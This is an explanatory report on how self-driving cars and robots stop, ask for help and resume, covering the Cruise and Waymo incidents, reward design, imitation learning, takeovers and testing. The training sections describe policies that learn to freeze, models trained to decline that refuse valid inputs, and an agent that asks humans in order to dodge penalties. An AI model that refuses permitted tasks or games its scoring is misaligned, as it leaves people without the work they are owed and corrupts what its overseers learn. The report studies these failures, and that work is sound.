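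Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the lane quickly because people had criticized them for blocking traffic. Nothing in the inquiry confirms this, but any company whose cars keep blocking traffic would obviously be tempted to do the same. The term "minimal risk condition" may add to the temptation by implying that the risk is minimal, which, as Koopman points out, it need not be.

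The car's software never identified that a person was underneath, and the car eventually stopped because of a check for mechanical trouble. Without that check, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The car took three seconds to stop after detecting the problem, although hard braking from 7.7 mph takes about half a second.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because they might try to pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary", in the company's words as quoted by NHTSA. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, in large part because, according to the DMV, the company had not disclosed that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

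### The freeway work zones

Cruise's car carried out a fallback it should have skipped. Waymo's cars made the opposite error in April and May 2026, when they drove into freeway work zones at speed without falling back. A recall followed in June, covering all 3,871 fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway trips, according to the report NHTSA published.

One of the two causes Waymo gave was misplaced priority on avoiding other freeway hazards. A closed lane contains no traffic, so a car moving away from a truck may drive between two cones to reach the emptiest space on the road. Waymo has not confirmed that this happened, but it would explain how software could detect the cones and still steer the car into the lane behind them.

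The June remedy's rule of slowing down in a suspected construction zone has no effect if the software doesn't detect a possible zone, and it doesn't get the car out of one. A car that stops in a closed lane may block construction vehicles, while one that leaves has to merge into fast traffic from a low speed. Waymo seems to have recognized this problem, because the remedy also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

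The remedy did not end the problem. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

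On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV noted the incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets. It issued its two November recalls soon afterwards, according to Sinkewicz's *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (2026).

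### What a needless stop costs

A car should not stop every time it suspects a work zone, even though entering one is dangerous. Most suspicions will be wrong, and a needless stop puts other people at risk.

A sudden stop usually endangers the driver behind first. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 mph, 20 metres apart, and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². If the first car brakes at 3 m/s², the second stops with almost 12 metres to spare. If the first car brakes at 7 m/s², the second hits it at about 16 mph. Many drivers follow too closely for a hard stop, so a self-driving car has to allow for it. The car can measure the gap behind it and brake more gently when the gap is short, provided the danger ahead is far enough away.

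A stopped car can also block emergency vehicles, as happened during the San Francisco blackout. How much harm it does depends heavily on where it stops. According to a statement quoted by the California State Assembly, failures reported by the public were concentrated on downtown streets, transit routes, intersections and the 12% of San Francisco's streets that account for more than 68% of severe or fatal crashes. Many robotaxi stops therefore happen where a blockage is most harmful. The pattern doesn't show that the cars fail more often per mile there, because robotaxis probably drive more on those streets and more people are around to report failures.

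Passengers may be stranded as well. A passenger stopped on a city street can usually get out and walk, but on a freeway, getting out may be more dangerous than staying inside. The first Cruise field staff to arrive took 10 to 15 minutes to reach the collision in central San Francisco, and a car on a distant freeway could wait much longer.

These costs explain why slowing down is such a useful middle course. Suppose, with invented penalties, that driving into a real work zone at full speed costs 500, and stopping in a live lane costs 40 whether or not there is a zone. Slowing down costs 60 if there is a zone and 5 if there isn't. If p is the probability of a zone, the expected costs are:

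- drive on: 500p
- slow down: 60p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 55p
- stop: 40

The car should slow down once p passes about 1% and stop only when p is above about 64%. If stopping on an empty shoulder carried a penalty of 10 instead of 40, the threshold for stopping would fall to about 9%. A car with a good place to stop can therefore stop at a much lower p than one without.

### When cutting the power is not safe

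A stopped car can at least switch off its motor without falling over. For some other robots, losing power is itself dangerous.

The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop for industrial machines. Category 0 cuts the power to the motors immediately. Category 1 uses the motors to halt the machine, then cuts the power. Category 2 also halts the machine but leaves the power on so that the motors can hold it in position. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, uses the same categories.

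A robot arm may be holding a car door when its camera loses sight of a worker. Cutting the power normally makes brakes clamp the arm's joints, but a suction gripper may drop the door when its pump stops. ISO 10218 therefore requires designers to prevent a loss of power from releasing a load dangerously, for example with a valve that maintains the suction or a spring-closed gripper. Alternatively, the arm can stop with its power on. A separate safety function then has to monitor the arm and cut the power if it moves, because a control error could start it moving while someone is within reach.

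Holding still can be harmful too. If the arm has pinned the worker against a table, locked brakes keep the worker trapped. The standard also calls for a way to move the joints without drive power, so people nearby can free someone. The woman in the Cruise collision was also trapped, but the car had to stay still until firefighters could get her out, because moving it even a few feet would have been dangerous.

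A robot that walks on two legs needs power to stay upright. If a 70 kg robot collapses and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, it releases about 550 joules, roughly as much energy as it would have moving at 4 m/s (9 mph). An emergency stop button that cuts the power could therefore drop the robot on the person who pressed it. It would be safer for the robot to widen its stance, crouch or kneel before switching off. But it can only do this safely if the floor around it is clear and level, which its sensors may be unable to confirm. Stopping is easier for a four-legged robot, which can often lower its body onto the ground where it stands.

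ISO 25785-1 is a standards project on industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, including legged ones. Its main difficulty is that the usual safe state, with the power off, is safe only once the robot is down on the ground. Designers have to show that the robot can still get down after a fault, so some sensors, computing and motor power must keep working after the failure that triggered the stop.

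Hovering gives a drone time to look again or ask for help, but only while its battery lasts. If it loses power at a height of 30 metres, it hits the ground after about 2.5 seconds at up to 24 m/s (54 mph). Suppose it has three minutes of flight left and needs two to return to its launch point. It has to leave within a minute, even if no one has answered, and a careful operator would bring it back sooner to keep a reserve for wind. If it can't return, it has to land on ground it may not see clearly. A fixed-wing drone can't hover, so the closest it can come to stopping is to circle.

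Designers can plan in advance for all these machines to stop safely. A drone can keep a list of landing sites it has already seen, and a robot arm can avoid carrying heavy parts over places where people work.

### Starting again

The Cruise car started moving again after a twentieth of a second, though nothing else had changed. A better rule is that a machine may resume only when it has new evidence about the doubt that made it stop. For example, a car that stopped because of dirt on a lens needs a clean image, and one that stopped because of an unclear signal needs a human's answer or a better view.

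Waiting can provide evidence, but only when the hazard would probably have shown itself in the meantime. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone is behind a parked van, and that such a person would step out within ten seconds half the time. If nobody appears in ten seconds, the chance falls to about 5%. But a person trapped under a car won't step out, so waiting provides no evidence that the space under the car is clear. Koopman's condition for moving after a collision is therefore that the location of every vulnerable road user must be unambiguous, including anyone who might be under the car.

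The reason a machine stopped should determine who may authorize it to restart. A car that paused for a pedestrian can go once its own sensors show that the pedestrian has left. After a possible injury, a human should decide, and the emergency services should take over the decision once they arrive. Responders reached the Cruise car about eight minutes after the collision and asked the remote staff to keep it in place.

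The human also needs enough information to decide. The first clip that Cruise's remote staff received lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. In factories, resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine, which takes a separate, deliberate command. The reset control for a fenced robot should also be outside the fence, where the person using it can see that nobody is left inside. A remote agent would similarly need a view all around the car and, after a collision, someone at the scene to look underneath.

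When California officials close off an emergency area, self-driving cars already inside have to leave, Automotive Fleet reports. A car that has stopped there because it can't interpret the scene may be unable to leave by itself, so the company needs a remote or local human who can get it out. If someone may be under the car, officials at the scene should be able to order it to stay where it is.

A fleet also needs rules for resuming. After the April work-zone incidents, Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. The committee restricted it again after the May incidents. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June. The recall report gives these dates but no test results, and it mentions no requirement for anyone outside the company to approve the restart.

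The DMV now makes that decision in California. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that its corrections work, and Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timeline. Waymo itself imposed the pause in other states, so it can presumably end it there without California's approval.

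Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in certain weather, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. It could therefore allow a partial return, for instance by first letting a few cars use stretches of freeway with no scheduled roadworks, and extend the permission as evidence accumulates. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can take over before a car enters a closed lane. Each takeover of this kind would count against a restart, even though the car never entered the lane.

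## Training the policy

A designer can write rules for when a machine should look, ask or stop. Many newer robots and cars instead run a neural network that learned its behaviour from examples or by trial and error. Such a network will ask or stop only if it has an action for doing so and its training favoured that action.

### How rewards set the asking threshold

Suppose that during training a right action earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c and a question costs h. If the agent is right with probability p, acting earns on average

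p − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c,

while asking earns −h. The agent should therefore ask when

p < (c − h) / (1 + c).

Suppose a correct action earns 1 point, a mistake loses c = 9 points, and asking loses h = 0.2. The threshold for acting is then 0.88. An agent that is 85% sure loses 0.5 points on average by acting and 0.2 by asking, so it asks. If the designer rewards success but doesn't penalize mistakes (c = 0), the threshold is below zero and the agent always guesses instead of asking.

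This scoring gives no credit for what happens after the question. If the agent also earns the point when the human's answer leads to the right action, the threshold becomes q − h / (1 + c), where q is how often the human is right. If the human is always right, the threshold is 0.98 with the same penalties, and 0.80 even with c = 0. If the human is right 95% of the time, it is 0.93 with c = 9.

The first scoring also lets an agent avoid the penalty for a mistake by asking a human. Suppose the robot is right 85% of the time and the human only 70%. The robot still asks, because it loses 0.2 points for a question whatever the human answers. If the human's mistakes also count, asking loses 2.2 points on average and acting loses only 0.5. The designer should therefore score the final result, whoever caused it. Questions still need a penalty, because if h = 0 and the human is always right, the confidence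 threshold for acting is 1 and the robot asks about everything.

### Trial and error with hidden objects

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. To train one for scenes it can only partly see, designers typically use a simulator:

1. Generate many scenes that differ in what is hidden, such as streets with a child behind some of the parked vans.
2. Give the policy only what the real sensors would show, plus a memory of earlier observations.
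3. Let it act, and score the result.
4. Adjust the network so that actions with better results than expected become more likely.
5. Repeat, often millions of times.

Nobody has to demonstrate how to look. If edging forward before passing a van prevents enough collisions, the rewards will favour it.

Memory matters because the best action in a partially observable problem generally depends on everything the agent has seen and done, as Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*. A drawer looks the same after a robot has searched it and closed it again, so a robot without a memory could search it forever. The full history soon becomes too long to use, so designers usually keep the last few observations or a running summary.

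Hu and colleagues trained robots to find and pick up objects they could barely see or not see at all. A second network, the critic, estimated how good each action was. During training, the critic received extra information, such as the true position of the object, which the policy never got. The policy then learned to repeat its past actions, each with the weight

exp(A / β),

where A is how much better the critic rates the action than the policy's average one, and β sets how strongly to favour good actions. With β = 1, an action rated one point better than average gets a weight of 2.7, and one rated a point worse gets 0.37.

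The method did better than both plain imitation and the same method without the extra information. In the five tasks on real robots, the trained policy searched for the object, then handed over to π0, a general vision-language-action model, to grasp it. The robots learned to look, but a designer had set up the search as a separate task.

Hu and colleagues trained on real robots partly because cameras and touch sensors are hard to simulate accurately. The uncertainty a policy faces in simulation may differ from what it faces in the real world. If a simulator adds fresh random noise to every image, a second look always helps, and the policy learns to wait for one. Raindrops on a real lens stay in place between images, so the same policy would wait without getting a clearer view.

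Trial and error can also produce a car that freezes. Suppose crossing a junction earns 1 point, a collision loses 1,000 and standing still scores 0. A half-trained policy that collides in 1% of its crossings loses about 9 points per attempt on average, so it learns to stand still and then gets no practice at crossing. Designers can start with easier junctions and penalize each second of waiting, but too large a penalty teaches the car to cross when it should wait.

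### The imitation gap

Imitation learning avoids much of this trial and error. An expert performs the task, and the network learns to give the same action for the same observation. If the expert has the robot's limited view, the demonstrations will include the expert's movements to see better. In *EgoReveal* (2026), people wear camera glasses while they handle partly hidden objects, and a robot's camera arm learns from how the glasses moved. *Learning to See While Learning to Act* (2026) describes a policy that learns to choose its viewpoint together with its next movement. The policy outperformed others that had several fixed cameras when objects were hidden.

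In simulation, however, the teacher is usually a program that can read the position of every object. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) show in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that when several states look the same to the student, it learns the average of what the teacher does in them. They call the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap.

Suppose a teacher that can see behind vans drives past them at 12 mph when there is a child behind them and at 25 mph when there isn't. If there is a child behind 3% of vans, a student that can't see behind them and minimizes its average squared error will drive past every van at 0.03 × 12 + 0.97 × 25, or about 24.6 mph. The student also won't edge forward to look, because the teacher never needed to.

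Weihs and colleagues give the example of an agent in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher always walks straight to the goal. The student can't see that far, so it learns to step left or right at random until it is close enough to see an end. If it has to get nine steps from the middle to see an end, stepping at random takes 81 steps on average, while walking steadily in either direction would take nine.

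Their other example has a safe option. One of four doors opens with a code and always gives 1 point. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2 points each, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the best door, so its student picks one of those three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, although the first door would have given it 1. Like the door with the code, asking and stopping are the best choices for an agent that doesn't know the state, but a teacher that knows the state never demonstrates them.

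According to *RAIL* (2026), the gap between teacher and student disappears when the teacher's action depends only on what the student can also observe. Otherwise, more demonstrations of the same kind don't help. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) covers models that answer questions about images. It says the student needs to know when to look closer, where to look, and what to answer after looking. A teacher that is given the relevant part of the image at the start teaches only what to answer.

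### Closing the gap

One remedy is to restrict what the teacher can see. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth et al., 2025) tested this in CARLA simulations. It modified an existing teacher program to ignore road users outside the student's camera view, slow down at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room for oncoming cars when turning across traffic. It then trained the same student network on equal amounts of data from the original and modified teachers.

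The student's driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. On routes of about 2 km, it rose from 22.5 with the old teacher to 34.1 with the restricted one. On routes of about 150 m, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The two teachers scored the same, so the student improved because the restricted one was easier to imitate.

Nguyen and colleagues changed both what the teacher could see and how cautiously it drove, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. The new teacher demonstrates slowing down when visibility is poor, but it doesn't ask questions or move to get a better view. *Racing the Clock* (2026) applies a similar remedy to robots that search for objects, and compares a teacher given the object's location with one that has to search room by room.

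A second remedy is to imitate the teacher only where imitation can work. Weihs and colleagues train an extra network to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations. Where it predicts well, the student mostly imitates. Where it predicts badly, as in the middle of the corridor, the student mostly learns from rewards:

loss = w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × reward loss,

where w is close to 1 if the prediction is good. Across 13 tasks, this did better than imitation alone, rewards alone or fixed combinations of the two. Imitating first and switching to rewards later can fail because the student has to unlearn its habits. At the four doors, it would have to stop opening the other three and then hit on the code by chance.

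*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) instead has the designer specify a range of plausible costs for exploring, which the agent uses where the demonstrations don't show how to explore. In Hu and colleagues' method, a critic uses hidden information only to rate actions that the robot chose without it, so the robot never has to copy a movement it could not have known to make.

### Learning from takeovers

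Even with a suitable teacher, a student that makes a small mistake can end up in a situation that no demonstration covers. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a first policy on demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each one with the right action.
4. Add these examples to the data, retrain and repeat.

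Labelling every situation is tedious, so in a later version, HG-DAgger, a human watches and takes over only when necessary. *Learning When to Ask for Help* (2023) contrasts this method, which needs someone to watch all the time, with "robot gated" methods, in which the robot requests the takeover and the designer has to find a rule for when it should.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) presents AIM, a system that learns to predict when the expert would step in. AIM gives a score of −1 to the expert's actions and +1 to the student's actions where they differ clearly from the expert's. It also passes high scores back to earlier moments, so that the student can request help before the mistake. The paper found that a simpler rule, requesting help when an ensemble of networks disagrees by more than a fixed amount, produced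 needless requests on curves the car could already handle and failed to request help when a car ahead suddenly turned.

In a driving simulator, each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. AIM reached a success rate of 82% on new roads, close to the expert's own 84%. The human-gated method reached 61%, two methods with uncertainty thresholds reached 60% and 58%, and plain imitation reached 33%. The expert was a neural network, so it never got tired or distracted. The requests for help made training more efficient and led to better driving. But Cai and colleagues tested each finished policy without letting it request help, so the results don't show whether it would do so at the right times on the road.

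Real drivers' takeovers are less reliable examples to learn from. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Some drivers took over too late and others needlessly, so copying them directly can teach the car to react late or to give up a reasonable manoeuvre.

For the six seconds before each takeover, the software generates 134 possible paths. Five start the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and most of the others are variations on the car's own plans. A separate network scores all the paths, and the best one replaces the recorded path as the training example if it scores clearly higher. This happened in about a third of cases. The table gives success rates in 587 computer reconstructions of real takeover scenes not used in training.

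| Scene | Before | Copying drivers | Improved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.4% | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Junction | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.3% |
| Left turn across traffic | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All scenes | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

Copying the drivers made the car slightly worse in two kinds of scene. With the improved examples, it braked earlier and harder for a pedestrian in one scene and avoided a collision. But the other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. Ren and colleagues also list checks for collisions and invalid plans, so a car that had become too cautious might have passed.

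Training on takeovers can make a policy too cautious, because a driver may take over out of nervousness when the vehicle has made no error. If test drivers take over near every cyclist, a car that copies them will learn to brake for every cyclist. *DRARL* (2025) sorts robotaxi takeovers with a detector for unfamiliar situations. If the detector finds nothing unusual, the software treats the takeover as casual and does not update the policy. This kept the policy from becoming too conservative, but such a filter could also discard takeovers where the car made a confident error in a familiar scene.

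The absence of a takeover can also mislead. If a car passes a van at 25 mph and nobody is behind the van, the driver has no reason to step in, and the log records the speed as correct. A car learns from takeovers mostly about hazards that appeared, and little about how carefully to approach places where one could have appeared.

Simulated experts avoid the problem of nervousness, but they can bring back the imitation gap. In *TakeAD* (2025), a program with perfect perception monitors the simulated car and takes over when it detects abnormal driving or a risk of collision. If the program brakes for a pedestrian the car can't see, the car receives a correction with no cause in its own sensor data. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) first trains the car on an expert's takeovers, then adds trial and error in reconstructions of the same scenes, which at least lets the car learn what works with its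 own sensors.

### Robots that learn from experience

The best-known recent example with robot arms is π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained it on demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections:

1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
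2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The software labels each action "positive" if it improved that prediction by enough, and "negative" otherwise. It always labels human corrections "positive".
4. The policy trains on all the actions together with their labels. When it runs, the software gives it the label "positive", so that it produces the better kind of action.

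On two of the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, learning from its own experience more than doubled the robot's successes per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. The success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. In a separate test, it learned to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, and succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections.

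The robot learned to succeed more often and faster. It receives a reward of −1 for each step, a large penalty for failure and nothing extra for success. Asking is not one of its actions, and stopping early counts as a failure. Amin and colleagues don't report whether the robot learned to look. To simplify, they assume that the current observation contains everything the robot needs to know, which is untrue when something is hidden.

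Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) introduces a model that matches such specialized versions on many tasks and can follow commands for tasks it was never trained on, such as using new kitchen appliances. These are again gains in ability. At one company that uses the earlier π0.6, humans still decided when to step in. The company credited the model with "less fatigue for our remote intervention team" in a comment on Physical Intelligence's website.

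Models trained only on tasks that make sense tend to carry on when given one that doesn't. When *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped the air. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave eight models instructions that contradicted themselves, contradicted the scene or were physically impossible. One of the models, π0.5, still completed the original task in 77% of these cases, compared with 95% when the instruction was valid. Even when the models failed to complete the original task, they usually started much as they would have with the valid instruction.

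Adding a prompt to check the task first did not reliably help. With one model, π0-FAST, the prompt lowered completion by 21 percentage points when the task instruction was invalid and by 39 points when it was valid.

Training a model to decline can make it decline when it shouldn't. *VLN-NF* (2026) reports that robots given a "not found" action and trained by imitation may give up before they have searched properly. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), two versions of a model declined a fifth of the valid images. A model that learns to decline in one situation may also fail to do so in another. One model trained to reject false questions about valid images got worse at declining questions about invalid ones, and its error rate rose from 45% to 74%. By the same logic, a robot that has learned to ask which cup the user means may still carry on when its camera is dirty.

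### A separate component that defers

A designer can leave the policy as it is and train a second component to decide whether the machine or an expert should act. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes the standard approach, which learns from cases where the expert's decision is known. Training penalizes the machine's mistakes when it acts and the expert's mistakes when it defers, and can add a penalty for the expert's time each time it defers.

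The component therefore learns where the human is more accurate than the machine, which can differ from where the machine's confidence is low. With the earlier penalties of 9 for a mistake and 0.2 for a question, the machine should defer to the human on a task where it is right 90% of the time and the human 99%. On blurred night images where it is right 70% of the time and the human 60%, it should make the decision itself, or stop if neither is accurate enough.

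Training a policy on a human's decisions requires a record of those decisions in similar cases, which a robot in a new home won't have. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies the harder problem in which the agent trains without the expert and then has to decide when to hand over control in unfamiliar conditions. KnowNo needs no extra training, only calibration.

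### Learned and readable thresholds

A threshold inside a trained network is much harder to check than a written rule such as "ask if the estimated chance of success is below 0.93". AIM's rule is partly readable, since it requests help when its score is in the top 5% of scores from the student's past driving. But that 5% is not the probability of an accident, and the situations it covers change as the student learns.

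AIM's advantage over fixed thresholds, 82% against about 60%, may come partly from the signal those thresholds used. They were applied to disagreement between networks, which was a poor guide to when the expert would step in. A hand-set threshold on a well-calibrated probability of success might have done better, but Cai and colleagues did not test one. Learned rules do have one advantage over the simple formula, which considers one decision at a time. A trained policy can learn to ask a question now when doing so will avoid three later.

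A designer can train a network to estimate how likely the robot and the human are to be right, and set the costs by hand. The formula q − h / (1 + c) then turns those estimates into a decision. An inspector can check the network's calibration and dispute the costs separately.

The company can also change the costs without retraining. During a blackout that floods its remote staff with requests, it could raise the cost of a question from 0.2 to 2. With c = 9 and a human who is right 95% of the time, the threshold would fall from 0.93 to 0.75, and cars would ask only when their confidence was below that level. A policy that learned when to ask on ordinary days would keep using the old threshold unless its training had included such blackouts.

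## Testing the policy before release

Someone has to check how the policy behaves before release, whether a designer wrote its thresholds or training produced them. The agent has to act safely when its perception is inconclusive. It also has to recognize that it is uncertain, because an agent that avoids a hazard by luck may not avoid the next one. And it can't stop or ask for help so often that it blocks roads or overwhelms the people who answer.

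### Scoring both kinds of mistake

If a test counts only collisions, a car that never moves gets the best score. The table below instead uses invented penalties for each action in each actual situation.

| True situation | Proceed | Look again | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard ahead | 1,000 (wrongful proceeding) | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| No hazard | 0 | 1 | 5 | 40 (needless stop) |
| No hazard, ambulance behind | 0 | 10 | 50 | 300 (needless stop) |

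Looking and asking only postpone the decision, so the tester adds their penalties and keeps scoring until the agent proceeds or stops.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 trials without ambulances, 100 of them with a hazard. Policy A proceeds wrongly in 5 trials and never stops needlessly, for a total penalty of 5,000. Policy B proceeds wrongly once but stops needlessly in 90 of the 900 clear trials, for a total penalty of 4,600, so B scores better. But test courses contain far more hazards than real roads. If only one real scene in 1,000 has a hazard, A's expected penalty per 1,000 scenes is 50 and B's is about 4,000. The tester should report the two error rates separately, and combine them only by using hazard frequencies measured on the road.

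The table also gives a perfect score to a car that passes a van at 25 mph when no one is behind it, even though the car would have hit a child who ran out. The tester can catch this by running each scene twice, once with a child-sized dummy behind the van and once without. The car's sensors receive the same data until the dummy moves, so the car should approach with equal care both times. For a household robot, the two scenes could be a table with one blue cup and a table with two, and the robot should ask only at the second table. The tester can check whether the policy detected the difference by logging its uncertainty estimates.

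### Staged scenes and searches for failures

On a test track, a tester can pull a dummy into the road from behind a parked vehicle. This checks the whole system, from sensors to brakes, with real light and real tyres. In 2019 the American Automobile Association ran such tests on four production cars with automatic emergency braking. In 89% of runs at 20 mph, the cars hit a child dummy that came out from between two parked cars. Newer systems may well do better, and a robotaxi, unlike these cars, chooses its own approach speed. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires companies to test under controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads "as closely as practicable" before they use public roads.

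Track tests are slow. A crew that resets the van and dummy 30 times a day needs 100 days for 3,000 runs. A company that knows the scenes in advance can also tune its software to them, so the tester should vary the gap, the lighting and the dummy's speed without telling the company.

A simulator can run thousands of scenes overnight, and search software can make each one harder than the last. The software starts with a scene, such as a child running out from behind a van, and measures how narrowly the car misses the child. It then changes the child's speed or the van's position in whichever direction brings the car closer to a collision, and repeats until the car fails.

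The search can find failures that no engineer thought of, but it doesn't show how often they would happen. To estimate that, the tester must correct for the extra danger in the simulation. Suppose a child runs out at one van in 100,000, and the simulator raises this to one in 100. Each collision then counts as a thousandth of a collision. If 10,000 simulated vans produce five collisions, the estimated rate is 5 / 1,000 / 10,000, or one per two million vans. Without raising the danger, the tester would need about ten million runs to see five collisions.

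Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres when they mattered most, and corrected for this in the same way. A real self-driving car drove on test tracks among these virtual vehicles. The method measured the car's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic would have.

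The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumed frequencies and on how realistic the simulated sensor errors are. If children actually run out at one van in 10,000, the collision rate in the example is ten times higher than estimated.

### Proofs and verified monitors

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases that no search would find. The contingency planner that Nyberg and colleagues tested at the crest of a hill has such a guarantee. Testers still have to check the assumptions, because in Wang and colleagues' simulations, an inaccurate model of the car's own controls led to collisions even with a worst-case planner.

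Proving such a guarantee for a large neural network is much harder than proving it for a short program. Designers can therefore leave the network unproven and put a simple monitor between it and the controls:

1. The learned planner proposes the next stretch of the path.
2. The monitor checks one property, for example that the car could still stop within the clear distance afterwards.
3. If the path passes, the car follows it.
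4. If not, the car carries out the braking plan that the monitor approved one step earlier.

Engineers then need to verify only the monitor and the braking plan. The proof doesn't cover perception, so if the software misses a person in the road, the monitor will approve a path through that person. The proof doesn't limit needless stops either, since a car that never moves satisfies the property. The safety filter in Nyberg and colleagues' hill test, for example, made the car brake hard on an empty road.

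Testers should count how often the monitor overrides the planner. Overrides are much more common than collisions, so a few thousand runs may be enough to compare two versions of the software. But a lower count needs checking, because it can mean either that the planner has improved or that the monitor is detecting fewer hazards.

### Removing sensors and human help

In another kind of trial, testers deliberately cut a camera's power, smear its lens or delay the remote link, and record which fallback the car selects. A smeared lens is usually the harder test because the camera still produces plausible images, so the fault is less obvious than a dead camera. The timing of the fault also matters, because a car that handles a lost camera at a red light may not handle it halfway through a merge.

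Testing failures in combination quickly increases the number of trials. Ten components have 10 single failures and 45 pairs, so testing each in 20 scenes takes 1,100 trials. Testing three failures at once would add 120 combinations, or 2,400 trials. Such trials can show that a particular fallback works, but not how often the failures will occur in service.

Human help needs to be tested in the same way. A tester could give a simulated car the wrong answer that the Waymo in Austin received about the school bus, and see whether it proceeds. Another test, based on the San Francisco blackout, could have a thousand simulated cars ask for confirmation within a few minutes while the normal number of agents is on duty. Testing one car at a time would probably not have revealed the problem that occurred in the blackout.

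### What a clean record shows

If a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If one of the 3,000 fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%, and the tester needs about 4,750 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 0.1%.

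Whether a 0.1% failure rate is good depends on what counts as a trial. If each trial consists of passing one parked van, and a trip passes 100 of them, the policy fails on almost one trip in ten.

Rare events require an impractical amount of testing. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of US drivers. A fleet of 4,488 cars, the size of Waymo's in November 2026, could cover that distance in about seven months if each car averaged 25 mph for 12 hours a day, but the cars would already be on the road by the time the result was known.

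Related trials are worth less than independent ones. Suppose the 3,000 trials are 30 scenes with 100 repeats each. If the outcome depends entirely on the scene, the tester has really run 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5%. With a correlation of only 0.1 between repeats of the same scene, the 3,000 trials are worth

3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 275

independent ones, for a bound of about 1.1%. Like the guarantee from conformal prediction, the bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials.

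A software update weakens the evidence further, because the earlier trials tested a different policy. If the company changes the software after 2,700 trials, the last 300 alone give a bound of 1%. A retrained network can behave differently even in scenes unrelated to the reason for retraining, so the earlier trials may not apply even if the company says the change affects only one function. After the company fixes a failure, the tester needs new scenes of the same kind. Passing the original scene again doesn't restore the clean record, because the fix may work only there.

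Small samples can also make one driver look better than another. Waymo's software avoided 12 of 16 simulated collisions and the model of an attentive human avoided 10. If the two had the same result in 14 cases, the software did better only in the other two, and chance alone would produce that result a quarter of the time.

### Limited release

A company can release the policy to a few cars on easy roads, with a specialist behind the wheel at first. Only this method tests the policy in the real mix of scenes, including ones that nobody thought to stage, but it exposes the public to any faults the earlier tests missed.

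California sets minimum distances for these stages. A company must drive 50,000 autonomous miles with a test driver before it may test cars without one. It must then drive another 50,000 without a driver before it may deploy driverless cars commercially, according to California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. For heavy trucks, each figure is 500,000. A company deploying cars must drive another 25,000 test miles to add a new area or type of road, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph.

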